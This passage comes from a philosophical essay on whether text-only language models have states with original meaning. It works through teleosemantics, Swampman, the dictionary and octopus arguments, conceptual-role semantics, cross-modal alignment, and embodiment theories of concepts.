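Searle and Jerry Fodor could accept all this, because they thought that machines like the two-bitser have only derived meaning. Dennett, however, claimed that human meaning is derived too, from evolution. He asks the reader to imagine sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401 to see the 25th century. To protect the capsule, the sleeper builds a robot around it that must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, since the sleeper can't help. The robot's purposes all come from the sleeper's, so on the usual view its states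 have only derived meaning. But natural selection built human bodies in much the same way, as machines that preserve and copy genes.

This is a good reply to the view that a state cannot have original meaning if it exists because of something else's purposes. It works less well if derived meaning requires an interpreter, because evolution does not interpret anyone's thoughts. The gardener's thoughts could then have original meaning despite their evolutionary history, and a network's states could have it despite being designed. That would depend mainly on whether the network's states keep their meaning when people interpret them differently.

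### The disjunction problem

A theory of original meaning has to explain how a state can be wrong. Suppose a designer trains a network to distinguish cows from camels, using photographs of cows in green pastures and camels on sand. One of its nodes activates for every cow in the training pictures. Later, it activates for an empty meadow but not for a cow on a beach. The node seems to represent cows, which would make both responses errors. But if a state represents whatever activates it, the node represents "cow in a pasture or empty meadow" and neither response is an error. Fodor and others call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

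Fred Dretske's early answer, from 1981, was that a state gets its meaning during a learning period. On this view, the node means "cow" because every training picture that activated it showed a cow, and activating for the empty meadow is a mistake. But those pictures all showed grass too. The node would also have activated for an empty meadow during training if the designer had included one, and it is hard to see why a picture she happened to leave out should not count toward what the node means.

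In Dretske's later theory, learning gives a state its role in producing behaviour because the state indicates something, and that is what the state means. The cow detector's state arguably means grass, because the training program strengthened connections from green areas of the pictures.

Ruth Millikan looked instead at whatever uses the state, which she called its consumer. On her theory, the state means whatever had to be true for the consumer to do its job in the past cases that explain why the arrangement persisted. For example, a frog snaps at small dark moving things, including pellets. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the thing was food, so the frog's state means something like "food there", and the state is wrong when a pellet triggers it.

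On Millikan's theory, the cow detector's meaning depends on its consumer. If a farmer uses it to count cows and keeps it because the counts are useful, the node means "cow". But the farmer is an outside user, like the drinks company in Panama. If the consumer is the network's own last layer, its job during training was to match the label, and the node might mean only "labeled 'cow'". Adding pictures of empty meadows and of cows on beaches to the training set would make "grass" a poor candidate for the node's meaning, but would not by itself settle whether the node means "cow" or "labeled 'cow'".

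Both philosophers' theories are versions of teleosemantics, on which a state's content depends on what it was selected to do. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so hearts were selected to pump, and pumping is their function. A heart that stops pumping fails at its function, and so does the frog's state when a pellet activates it.

Critics say that such histories rarely pick out a single content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this worry is misguided because they treat theories of content as scientific explanations, which need not settle every philosophical distinction. That is reasonable for a frog, since biologists can explain its behaviour without deciding whether it represents flies or food. Whether a network's state represents cows or pictures labelled "cow" matters more, because it determines whether the state is about anything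 outside the training data.

### The Swampman objection

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy, but he has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. If content depends on history, Swampman has no thoughts when he leaves the swamp, although his brain is just like Davidson's. Many people find this conclusion absurd, but Davidson accepted it, and Millikan accepts that the states of such a copy would have no content.

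The same thing could in principle happen to a network. Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion weights, and if each takes up 16 bits, a random number generator has one chance in 2 to the power of 128 billion of producing the same file. Every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both files. Yet according to teleosemantics, only the trained model would have states with content. Teleosemantics therefore implies, as Searle argued, that running the right program is not enough for content.

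Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that they only aim to explain the content of real brains and machines. Swampman's states would also begin to acquire functions as he learned. The objection is less serious in practice because nobody will ever generate a working language model by chance. But teleosemantics still implies that experiments on a finished network cannot establish what its states are about without information on how it came to have them.

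A theory based on structure might depend less on history. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) considers theories on which a set of states represents something partly because the relations among the states match the relations among the things they represent. The rat's place cells are the usual example. Such matches are too common to be enough on their own. The system must also use the match, and its success at some task must depend on how good the match is.

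Swampman could find Davidson's house in this way, using a map in his brain that matches the streets. But the theory requires a task, and something that arose by accident has no obvious task until it wants something or someone gives it one. Williams also warns that a match may be a side effect of another match. For example, an axis that orders historical events by date might help a model only because texts about different periods contain different words.

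### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière use teleosemantics to argue that even a text-only model can have states with original meaning, which they call intrinsic meaning. In the version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* published in 2026, such a state must meet two conditions:

1. It carries information about something in the world through an appropriate causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire.
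2. A history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

One view is that a model's state means lavender only if it carries information about lavender and the model uses the state because of that information. On this view, the first condition is easier to meet, because every effect carries some information about its causes. People who had seen and smelled lavender wrote much of the text from which the model learned about it, so one of the model's states can carry information about the plant indirectly.

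The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this function from an ultimate one, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument is about fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers often fine-tune a model to be helpful, harmless and accurate, and an answer's accuracy depends on the world. If fine-tuning for accuracy preserves a state because the information it carries helps the model give true answers, then carrying that information becomes the state's function. The model can have a state about lavender and still get facts about lavender wrong, just as the frog can snap at a pellet.

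One of their examples is a method called direct preference optimization. Suppose a judge compares two answers to whether lavender grows well in wet clay, and prefers the one that says it does not. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity that, in its simplest form, is

−ln(r / (1 + r))

Here r is the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed since fine-tuning began, divided by the corresponding factor for the rejected answer. At the start, r is 1 and the quantity is 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected answer's, r is 4 and the quantity falls to 0.22.

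The formula depends only on the probabilities of two texts and on which one the judge preferred, so it contains nothing about clay or lavender. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the selection history of current models does not make their states about the world. On this view, a model's states before fine-tuning represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. The paper also holds that a system may not need states about the world to understand things.

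The two views disagree about a case where every judge falsely believes that lavender needs wet soil. Fine-tuning would then favour states that help the model say that it does. These states would be accurate if they represent what people believe, but inaccurate if they represent what lavender needs. This is another case of the disjunction problem, with people's beliefs taking the place of grass in the earlier example.

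Coelho Mollo and Millière have a good answer for ordinary cases. Most judges who prefer the true answer do so because someone once watched lavender rot in wet clay, so the plant's behaviour is part of why the state survived fine-tuning. Some training also doesn't depend on human beliefs about the answer, as when a program rewards a model because the model's code passes a test or a proof checker accepts its proof. But such rewards are evidence for states about code and mathematics rather than about plants.

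A larger gap in the argument is that fine-tuning for accuracy may have preserved states for reasons other than their accuracy. A judge may prefer an answer for its tone or length, and the states that carry information about lavender may have formed before fine-tuning and survived because nothing disturbed them. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of one model with different judges, some rewarding true answers about lavender and others rewarding false ones. If a state's connection to lavender stayed the same in every copy, rewards for accuracy would be a poor explanation of why it survived.

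The argument from text prediction alone is more tentative. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions. In Othello, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Othello-GPT tracked the board without any fine-tuning, apparently because this helped it predict legal moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is most plausible that training selects for this kind of tracking where strict rules govern the text.

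Othello-GPT's representation of the board can be wrong, which is a requirement for anything to count as a representation. But the rules and the list of moves completely determine the board, so the model needs no information from outside the text. Gardening articles do not determine what lavender is like, since all of them could be mistaken.

### Borrowed standards and indirect contact

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a kind of selection but denies that it is the right kind. A frog goes hungry if it misjudges where the fly is, so selection among frogs depends on the world itself. A language model succeeds by producing suitable text. People who rate its answers do apply standards of truth, but those standards come from their own lives. Cojocariu therefore holds that the model is connected to the world only through the raters.

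Borrowed standards alone do not seem to be the problem. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs because a trainer, concerned for a future owner's safety, rewards it for stopping, but the dog still perceives the kerb. The text-only model lacks the dog's contact with the kerb itself, so the objection depends mostly on Cojocariu's second point, that having causes in the world is not the same as being in contact with it. The frog's detector stops firing if the fly leaves, but if all the lavender in the world died tonight, nothing in the model would change until it received text reporting the loss.

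Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a deadly near-vacuum and "heavy" things weigh much less. The model may still suggest a walk outside for fresh air. Cojocariu says its associations will begin to shift only when developers train it on the settlers' writing, and compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

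The comparison arguably helps the other side, because a map of Earth is still about Earth when it is on Mars. Being out of date is one way of being wrong, and a state can be wrong only if it is about something. People also think about things that no longer affect them. A settler's memory of a lavender hedge would not change if the hedge burned down, but it would still be a memory of that hedge. A model can also adjust to a description of Mars in its prompt without new training, much as LLaMA3-70B adjusted its answers to the examples in Xu and colleagues' prompts.

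The settler did once see the hedge, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a text-only model differs substantially from animals because it relies entirely on other people's reports. The disagreement is about whether reference requires direct contact at some point.

Cojocariu also compares networks to pictures. A photograph preserves the layout of a scene with a cat and was caused by light from the cat, but Cojocariu holds that it does not refer to the cat. This is a weaker objection to teleosemantics, because a camera does not use its photographs to do anything, whereas a model's states affect its later states and its answers. A comparable camera would guide its own behaviour by its pictures, and it would then be less obvious that those pictures have no original meaning.

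### A tuned controller

Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions may be too easy to meet. In a comment on their blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a common device for keeping temperature or speed steady. People tune both and judge whether they succeed.

A greenhouse heater shows how serious this objection is. At each moment, the controller compares the temperature with its target and sets the heater's power to

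P × error + I × (sum of past errors) + D × (rate of change of the error)

An engineer chooses the constants P, I and D. If she sets I to 0, the greenhouse settles slightly below the target, because the heater runs only while some error remains. She tries I = 2 and keeps it because the temperature reaches the target. Once the temperature is steady, the error and its rate of change are both 0, so the second term, I times the sum of past errors, supplies all the power. If the greenhouse loses 600 watts of heat, the sum must be 300, since 2 × 300 = 600. On a colder night, when it loses 800 watts, the sum rises to 400.

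The sum therefore carries information about heat loss, and the controller uses it. The engineer kept this setting because it made up for that loss. Both conditions seem to hold, but hardly anyone would say that a heater's controller has a concept of heat loss.

It seems better to accept that the controller's sum has a very simple kind of content. A defender could say that its meaning is only derived, because the engineer knew what the sum was for, whereas nobody chose the individual states of a language model. But it would be odd if a state had original meaning only because its designer did not understand it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that the sum has content with little change to their view, since they do not equate content with understanding. However, accepting it limits what their argument can show about concepts. The controller cannot use its sum to represent another greenhouse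 as losing more heat, so it fails the generality constraint. If a language model has a concept of lavender and the controller has no concept of heat loss, the difference lies in what they can do with their states.

Another commenter on the post objects that people supply all the meaning, because they write the text, set the goals and interpret the answers. But people can shape a state by writing text and setting goals without interpreting that state, as the trainer shapes the guide dog's perception of kerbs. Interpreting the answers would make the state's meaning derived only if a different interpretation changed what the state was about. According to teleosemantics, that would happen only if people's new use of the answers also led them to select for something different.

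### Content that does not fit human categories

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content might differ from human concepts because its training history is unlike any animal's, and categories that help it predict text or earn rewards may divide things up differently. For example, one state might group lavender with rosemary, gravel paths and advice against overwatering, because articles on dry gardens often mention them together. A researcher who looked only at the examples that activated it most strongly might see mostly lavender and call it "lavender". That name would be wrong even if the state carried information about the world and had the function of doing so.

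In that case, neither the designer nor the researcher would have fixed what the state is about, and the model would not have the gardener's concept. To test this, researchers need cases that fit only one of the two categories, such as lavender in a swampy meadow or rosemary on a gravel path. They could then steer the model along the feature direction and see whether its answers changed for lavender in particular or for dry gardens in general.

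It may also be unclear which system has the content. Many current products combine a language model with a search tool, a memory and programs it can run. The memory might contain a note that the hedge by the gate died in March. The model's weights carry no information about that hedge, but the combined system can use the note to order a replacement. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of such a system may get their content in different ways. The note might begin with derived meaning, because the gardener wrote it, while a state in the model that separates lavender from sage might get its meaning from training.

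## Whether text alone can connect a pattern to the world

The theory that a state gets its content from what it was selected to do gives one reason to think that a text-only model can have states about lavender. Other philosophers and computer scientists argue for a similar conclusion based on the relations among a model's states, the history of the words it learns, or the way text and images match. They are responding to two thought experiments, about a dictionary and an octopus, which seem to show that text alone is not enough to connect a model's states to the world.

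### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), gives two versions of the dictionary puzzle. In the easier one, the learner already speaks another language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Cryptologists who decipher ancient languages do something similar, but they can draw on their first language and their knowledge of the world. In the harder version, the learner has no first language, and Harnad thinks the task is impossible. His argument is roughly this:

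1. A symbol system handles its symbols only by their shapes, which are arbitrary.
2. Looking up a symbol leads only to more symbols.
3. People can interpret the symbols, but then the meaning depends on the people.
4. The symbols can therefore have meaning of their own only if some of them connect to something that is not a symbol.

Harnad looked for this connection in the senses. He thought it was too easy to say that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way", because most of the problem is finding the right way. If every dictionary entry already had such a connection, the definitions would be unnecessary.

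Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, but the second premise seems to apply to a text-only model too. A word's position in latent space, unlike its spelling, is not arbitrary, but it still relates the word only to other words.

Computers have since done something like the easier version. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite work in which computers translated between languages by aligning their word vectors, without information about which words meant the same. This method would not help a learner who had no first language, because it only links one set of words to another.

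In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models. In their story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics but has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. The octopus manages small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail because a useful answer requires connecting words to things.

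Their argument depends on two definitions, which Rhee (2026) summarizes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, because it has access to only one side of it.

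The prediction about the bear has not held up for language models. Within a few years, text-only chatbots could give sensible advice in such emergencies. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas these models learn from a large share of what people have written about bears and sticks, and that text contains much more useful information than the story suggests.

Bender and Koller also expected that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A text-only model cannot attempt this because it cannot receive the objects as input. Good advice about bears does not refute the claim about meaning either, because if meaning is a relation to something outside language, a system could produce suitable text without that relation.

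### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill reject that definition of meaning. People who know what a postage stamp is would also accept a stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. They didn't have to think of these examples in advance to have the concept. Each one is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. The concept's meaning is its role among other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

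On this theory, called conceptual-role semantics, a model has meanings if its internal states relate to one another in the right ways. We cannot rule this out from the model's training data and objective. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a learner may be able to recover these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

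They give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. It was given no zinc ions in training, but it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. The network presumably could learn this because many proteins in its data had folded around such ions. Text about lavender might similarly preserve a good deal of structure that comes from the plant.

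Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not others. They admit that the octopus is missing part of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like, but argue that people had a meaningful concept of water before they knew it was H₂O. The comparison is not quite fair, because those people could find water and drink it without knowing its composition, whereas the octopus has never had contact with a coconut.

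### One structure, many domains

A more general problem for conceptual roles is that one structure can fit many different things. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the circuit computes "and". But the same numbers could stand for bright and dim lights, and then the circuit would have nothing to do with logic.

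The interpretation can vary even within logic. If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit computes "or".

The more structure there is among a model's representations, the fewer ways there are to match them to the world. Suppose a model arranges seven unknown words evenly around a circle, and someone tries to match them to the days of the week. Of the 5,040 possible matchings, only 14 keep neighbouring days next to each other, because there are seven places to start and two directions to go round. If the model also marks two neighbouring words as the weekend, two matchings remain. If it also represents which of those two days comes just before the working week, only one remains.

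This works because the matcher already knows that the words are days. Seven people around a table could fit the same pattern of relations if "weekend" were replaced by, say, "wearing a hat". The mathematician Max Newman raised this kind of objection in 1928. Given enough objects, one can always define a relation among them that has the required structure.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that the relations cannot be chosen freely. The way of measuring distance in latent space is fixed, and the relations must correspond to recognizable ones, such as distance in time or one thing being a kind of another. These limits exclude the most contrived matches. But people are the ones who recognize these relations, so the reply does not explain why, for the model itself, the circle represents the order of the days rather than a seating plan.

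### Inherited reference

The history of the words might explain this. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that a name gets its reference when someone first gives it to a person or thing, and that later speakers pick it up from one another. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general words. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because others in the community can tell the difference.

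The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a version of Mandelkern and Linzen's example in which Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The proof was really Gödel's, but when Lucy repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in the same way, because its training text consists of words, rather than bare forms, that people have used to refer to things.

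This directly answers the octopus test, but Kripke also required a speaker who learns a name to intend to use it as the person they learned it from did. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, they are no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since few people could describe having it. They also say they know of no clear argument that models lack it.

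Søgaard thinks history alone is too weak a requirement. A badly trained model might learn only that capital letters often follow full stops, yet it would have the same connection to the history of "Peano" as a good one. He also imagines two models that complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because of the name "Benny". They learned from the same text, so their history does not explain why one seems to understand more.

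A defender could say that the two models differ in understanding but not in what their words refer to. That seems right, but the word "lavender" on a seed packet also refers to lavender, and the packet has no concepts. For a model to have the concept of lavender, something inside it must refer to lavender and help determine what the model does. Rhee similarly points out that a chain of speakers does not explain how a model's internal organization uses the reference it inherits.

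### Deference to other speakers

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a more demanding account, which Søgaard also discusses. He argues that chatbots could share human concepts, but that bare language models, which only continue text, could not.

What a system needs to represent depends on what it is for. A language model can output the name of the king who ruled England before King John by representing which sentences are common, without representing any kings. That would also explain why it repeats common misconceptions. A medical chatbot, however, fulfils its purpose only if its diagnoses are right, so it needs to represent the patient's rash and not just the word "rash". This part of the argument is close to the selection-history account.

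The chatbot has never seen skin, but people also have concepts of things they understand poorly. They can do this partly because they defer to others, in that they are ready to change how they use a word when someone better informed corrects them. A gardening chatbot might classify cotton lavender, a shrub in the daisy family, as a kind of lavender. If it stops doing so when a botanist corrects it, its use of "lavender" follows the botanist's.

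Deference could help explain how a model comes to have the human category and not merely a similar one. A state that grouped lavender with gravel paths would differ from the gardener's concept, but corrections could bring the two closer. The correction would have to change more than the chatbot's choice of word, though. If the chatbot stopped calling the shrub lavender but still inferred that it must smell and grow like lavender, it would have learned only a label. The correction may also not last beyond the conversation.

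Søgaard objects that fine-tuning might leave a language model unchanged, because it was already good at conversation. On Butlin's view, the fine-tuned chatbot would then understand language, but the identical original model would not. Defenders of history-based theories can accept that identical systems differ in reference, as some do for Swampman. A difference in understanding is harder to accept, because understanding seems to depend on what a system can do.

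Søgaard's other objection is more damaging to the distinction between chatbots and language models. Training on text also changes how a model uses words, and much of that text was written by experts. If a model predicts that botanists will call cotton lavender a true lavender, it makes errors, and training reduces them. Bare language models therefore seem to defer to experts too, at least in this sense.

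### Matching text to images

Søgaard argues that language models already have much of what they need to refer to things, because their latent spaces have a similar shape to those of vision models, which learn from images. He reasons that the two spaces could not be lined up if language models had learned only how words relate to one another. Since they can be lined up, he concludes that the models must have learned something about what the words refer to.

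*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), the experiment behind this argument, compared 14 language models with 14 vision models. Within each family of language models, the larger models had latent spaces more like those of the vision models. The researchers needed only a small number of images paired with words to fit a matrix W that turns the list of numbers for an image, v, into a point in the language model's space, W·v. They could then look for the words nearest to a new image's point. This worked well in many cases, although the results depended on factors such as how many meanings a word has.

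With a camera, a vision model and a few labelled pictures of other things, the octopus might similarly be able to pick out a coconut without having been shown one. That would suggest that fairly little had been missing from its knowledge of words.

In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, Eichholtz argues that the method of aligning the spaces brings in meaning from outside, which he calls semantic contamination. Eichholtz also argues that structural similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and that the system's states lack the historical and normative relations to things that many philosophers think reference requires.

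Labelled pictures clearly raise the worry about contamination, because the people who pair a picture with a word already know what the word refers to. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) provides a useful test because it matches images to words without any such pairs. The method searches for the assignment of words to images that makes the similarities among the images agree best with the similarities among the words.

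A small invented example shows how this can work. In the image space, a cat and a dog have a similarity of 0.8, a dog and a lorry 0.2, and a cat and a lorry 0.1. In the text space, the unknown words A and B have a similarity of 0.7, B and C 0.3, and A and C 0.1. Each possible assignment gets a score, which is the sum of the products of the corresponding similarities. If A is the cat, B the dog and C the lorry, the score is

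0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.63

Swapping the cat and the dog lowers the score only slightly, to 0.61, while swapping the cat and the lorry lowers it to 0.39. The method easily separates the animals from the lorry, but a little noise could make it confuse the cat with the dog.

Schnaus and colleagues found matches in many problems and, without any image-text annotation, built an image classifier that did better than a trivial one. This answers part of the objection about contamination. However, they also developed a way to select problems where a match was likely to succeed, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that such results come from restricted settings.

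Koepke and colleagues measured how closely the latent spaces of language models match those of vision models. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model's space and the ten nearest captions in a language model's space, then counted how many belonged to the same items. The average overlap was 13.5%, compared with about 1% by chance. When they searched among 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.8%. It did not drop this way between two vision models or between two language models.

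Among so many items, the nearest neighbours are very similar to the original, and the two kinds of model rank them by different similarities. For a photograph of a car, the vision model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the ten nearest items. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently. Such a match might connect "lavender" to pictures of flowering shrubs without distinguishing lavender from catmint.

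They also found that although earlier language models matched vision models better as they got stronger, recent models did not continue this trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and its match with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when the researchers shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The match did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical word problems.

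With good captions, the overlap between the best text and vision models was above 30%, while two models of the same kind reached about 50%. Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 items, so these results do not show that the finer structure matches.

A mathematical result makes it less likely that such matches are accidents. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under a certain type of training, models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. The proof requires that the data come from one world and that the training pairs relate the same states of it. Next-token prediction is a different type of training, which may be why language models match vision models only partly. The paper's own text encoder matched vision models better than language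 models 660 times its size did.

Two things can share a cause without either being about the other. Two photographs of a statue resemble each other because of the statue, but neither is a picture of the other. Søgaard partly accepts this. He claims only "weak" reference, which is reference to some representation of the world, and adds that people have no direct access to the world either. But the vision model's states must then be about something themselves, and the match between the models does not explain how they are. The match is mainly evidence of how much information about visible things text contains.

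### Floridi and colleagues' circumvention thesis

A critic can accept that text contains this information and still deny that the model refers to anything. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using text whose words people have already connected to the world.

They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult reliable writing and interpret it, and can also experience the world directly. A model receives the question as tokens and produces more tokens, which a person then interprets. Floridi and colleagues call the model's answer sound if

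P_AI ⊆ P_human

Here P_AI is the set of claims a reader would take from the answer, and P_human is the set of claims an ideally informed person could take from reliable writing. If good gardening books support only the claims that lavender grows poorly in wet clay and that its roots may rot there, an answer that also claims lavender thrives in bogs is unsound.

A model could pass this test on every question and still have no grounding, so the formula does not establish the main thesis. Floridi and colleagues base their argument for that thesis on where the connections between words and the world come from. The people who wrote the training text connected their words to things through perception, action and taking part in a community where others can ask them for reasons. Training picks up patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world itself, and readers then interpret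 the model's output. Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model inherits the results of grounding but cannot ground anything itself, and that any of its states that track the world do so only through people's work.

The best reply is that people inherit much of their grounding too. Floridi and colleagues allow that someone can connect the word "Paris" to the city by reading reliable documents. If so, getting information from other people's writing doesn't by itself disqualify the model. They can point out that the reader has also seen other cities and can be held responsible for what she says. Those differences are real, but they don't show that inherited content can't be about Paris.

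The argument also seems to prove too much. Floridi and colleagues say that models that process photographs, and even robots, remain cut off from the world because they work with representations of it. But a robot's camera in a flower bed responds to the lavender itself, without anyone describing it first. Human brains also work with signals from the eyes. If processing representations ruled out contact with the world, people would lack that contact too, unless conscious experience made the difference. Floridi and colleagues do contrast a robot's processing with human experience, so their case against robots depends on a further claim about experience.

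Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that adding images is not enough, but for another reason. A model that takes in pixels might represent only patterns of pixels unless it has the right learning history.

### Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the stronger claim that a language model's outputs have no literal meaning. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models lack them.

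Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, even though the other reading would make it true. So what she meant by "bat" seems to depend on her intention. They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could mean something different in some possible language, and a speaker has to be using one language rather than another.

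These intentions need not be conscious or easy to put into words. A speaker has an implicit intention if an internal representation with the right content explains what she says. Sita associates two concepts with the word "bat", and her concept of the animal led her to speak.

The case against language models is that they have nothing like Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model assigns the same vector to "bat" whichever meaning the word has. They add that the model learns only which tokens follow which, and that the same type of network could process proteins or brain scans. They think readers supply the meaning when the model's outputs seem meaningful, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like an English sentence.

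The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. In later layers, the activation in a sentence about caves can differ from the one in a sentence about cricket. Rhee notes that models distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Researchers could change the activation from one sense to the other to test whether such a difference works like Sita's two concepts. If the model then wrote that the bat in the window had splintered, rather than that it had flapped its wings, an internal state would explain the model's choice of words, much as the definition of an implicit intention requires. Piantadosi and Hill defend a similar view of intentions, in which a model's words express the conceptual roles of its internal states.

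This reply leaves open whether the state is about real bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistics that accompany meaning, not to meaning itself.

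If a community used "petrol" for lavender and "lavender" for petrol, its members would write that petrol grows in dry soil, and the statistics of their text would differ from ours. To keep every statistic the same, they would have to either say many false things or live in a world with the same structure as ours but different things in it.

Someone who thinks reference depends on history can still accept the example. Two identical models could refer to different things because their training texts had different causes, just as Dennett's coin detector could detect quarters in the United States and quarter-balboas in Panama. On that view, a model's states may be about something even though the weights alone do not determine what it is.

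## Whether concepts require a body

A text-only model has never seen lavender, and it also has no hands to cut it with and no life that could go better or worse. People who say that concepts require a body may be making any of three claims:

- Concepts consist of sensory and motor states. The gardener's concept of lavender would consist partly of traces of its smell and of how it feels to cut.
- A thinker can acquire concepts only by sensing and acting, whatever the concepts consist of afterwards.
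- Nothing means anything to a system unless the system is a living body with something at stake.

These claims are independent. For example, a robot could learn to recognize lavender with its camera and gripper, then store what it learned in a format unrelated to vision or movement.

### Icons, categories and names

Harnad answered his dictionary puzzle by combining symbols with the senses. He distinguished discrimination (telling two inputs apart and judging their similarity) from identification (giving all members of a category the same name). He proposed that discrimination relies on iconic representations, analog copies of the pattern an object produces on the senses. To compare two horses, a system would lay one copy over the other and register the mismatch.

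Icons don't work for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Some views of a mule look like some views of a horse. So the system also needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from the things it might confuse with them. Harnad expected a neural network to find these features by adjusting its weights whenever someone told it the right name.

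A categorical representation leaves out everything that does not help to tell, for example, horses from mules, so it is closer to what the members of a category have in common than to their average. Harnad did not think this was enough for meaning. In his view, a system that can only produce "horse" in front of horses cannot yet form a thought about them, because meaning requires names that combine. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, the system can define "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes", where both conditions must hold, as with the pet fish. It could then recognize a zebra the first time it saw one.

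In Harnad's theory, the symbol "horse" is still arbitrary, and only its connection to horses is sensory. The theory therefore requires a thinker to have senses, but its thoughts need not consist of sensory states.

### Perceptual symbols

*Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999) proposes an account of concepts that uses no arbitrary symbols at all. When someone looks at lavender, attention picks out one component of the experience, such as the purple, and memory stores it. As memories of purple accumulate, they form what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can partly re-create the original brain states when nothing purple is around. People also build simulators for movements, such as lifting, and for inner states, such as hunger. Someone who has never seen purple snow can think about it by combining the simulators for purple and snow.

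Such symbols are "modal", meaning that they use the same brain systems as perception. An amodal symbol would belong to a separate system and would not resemble what it stands for, just as the word "chair" does not resemble a chair. Barsalou objects that nobody has explained how the brain would translate perceptions into amodal symbols or back again. And if an amodal symbol for dogs gets its meaning from stored perceptions of dogs, those perceptions could represent dogs without it. He also cites evidence that damage to the visual system disrupts thinking about birds, which people know mainly by sight.

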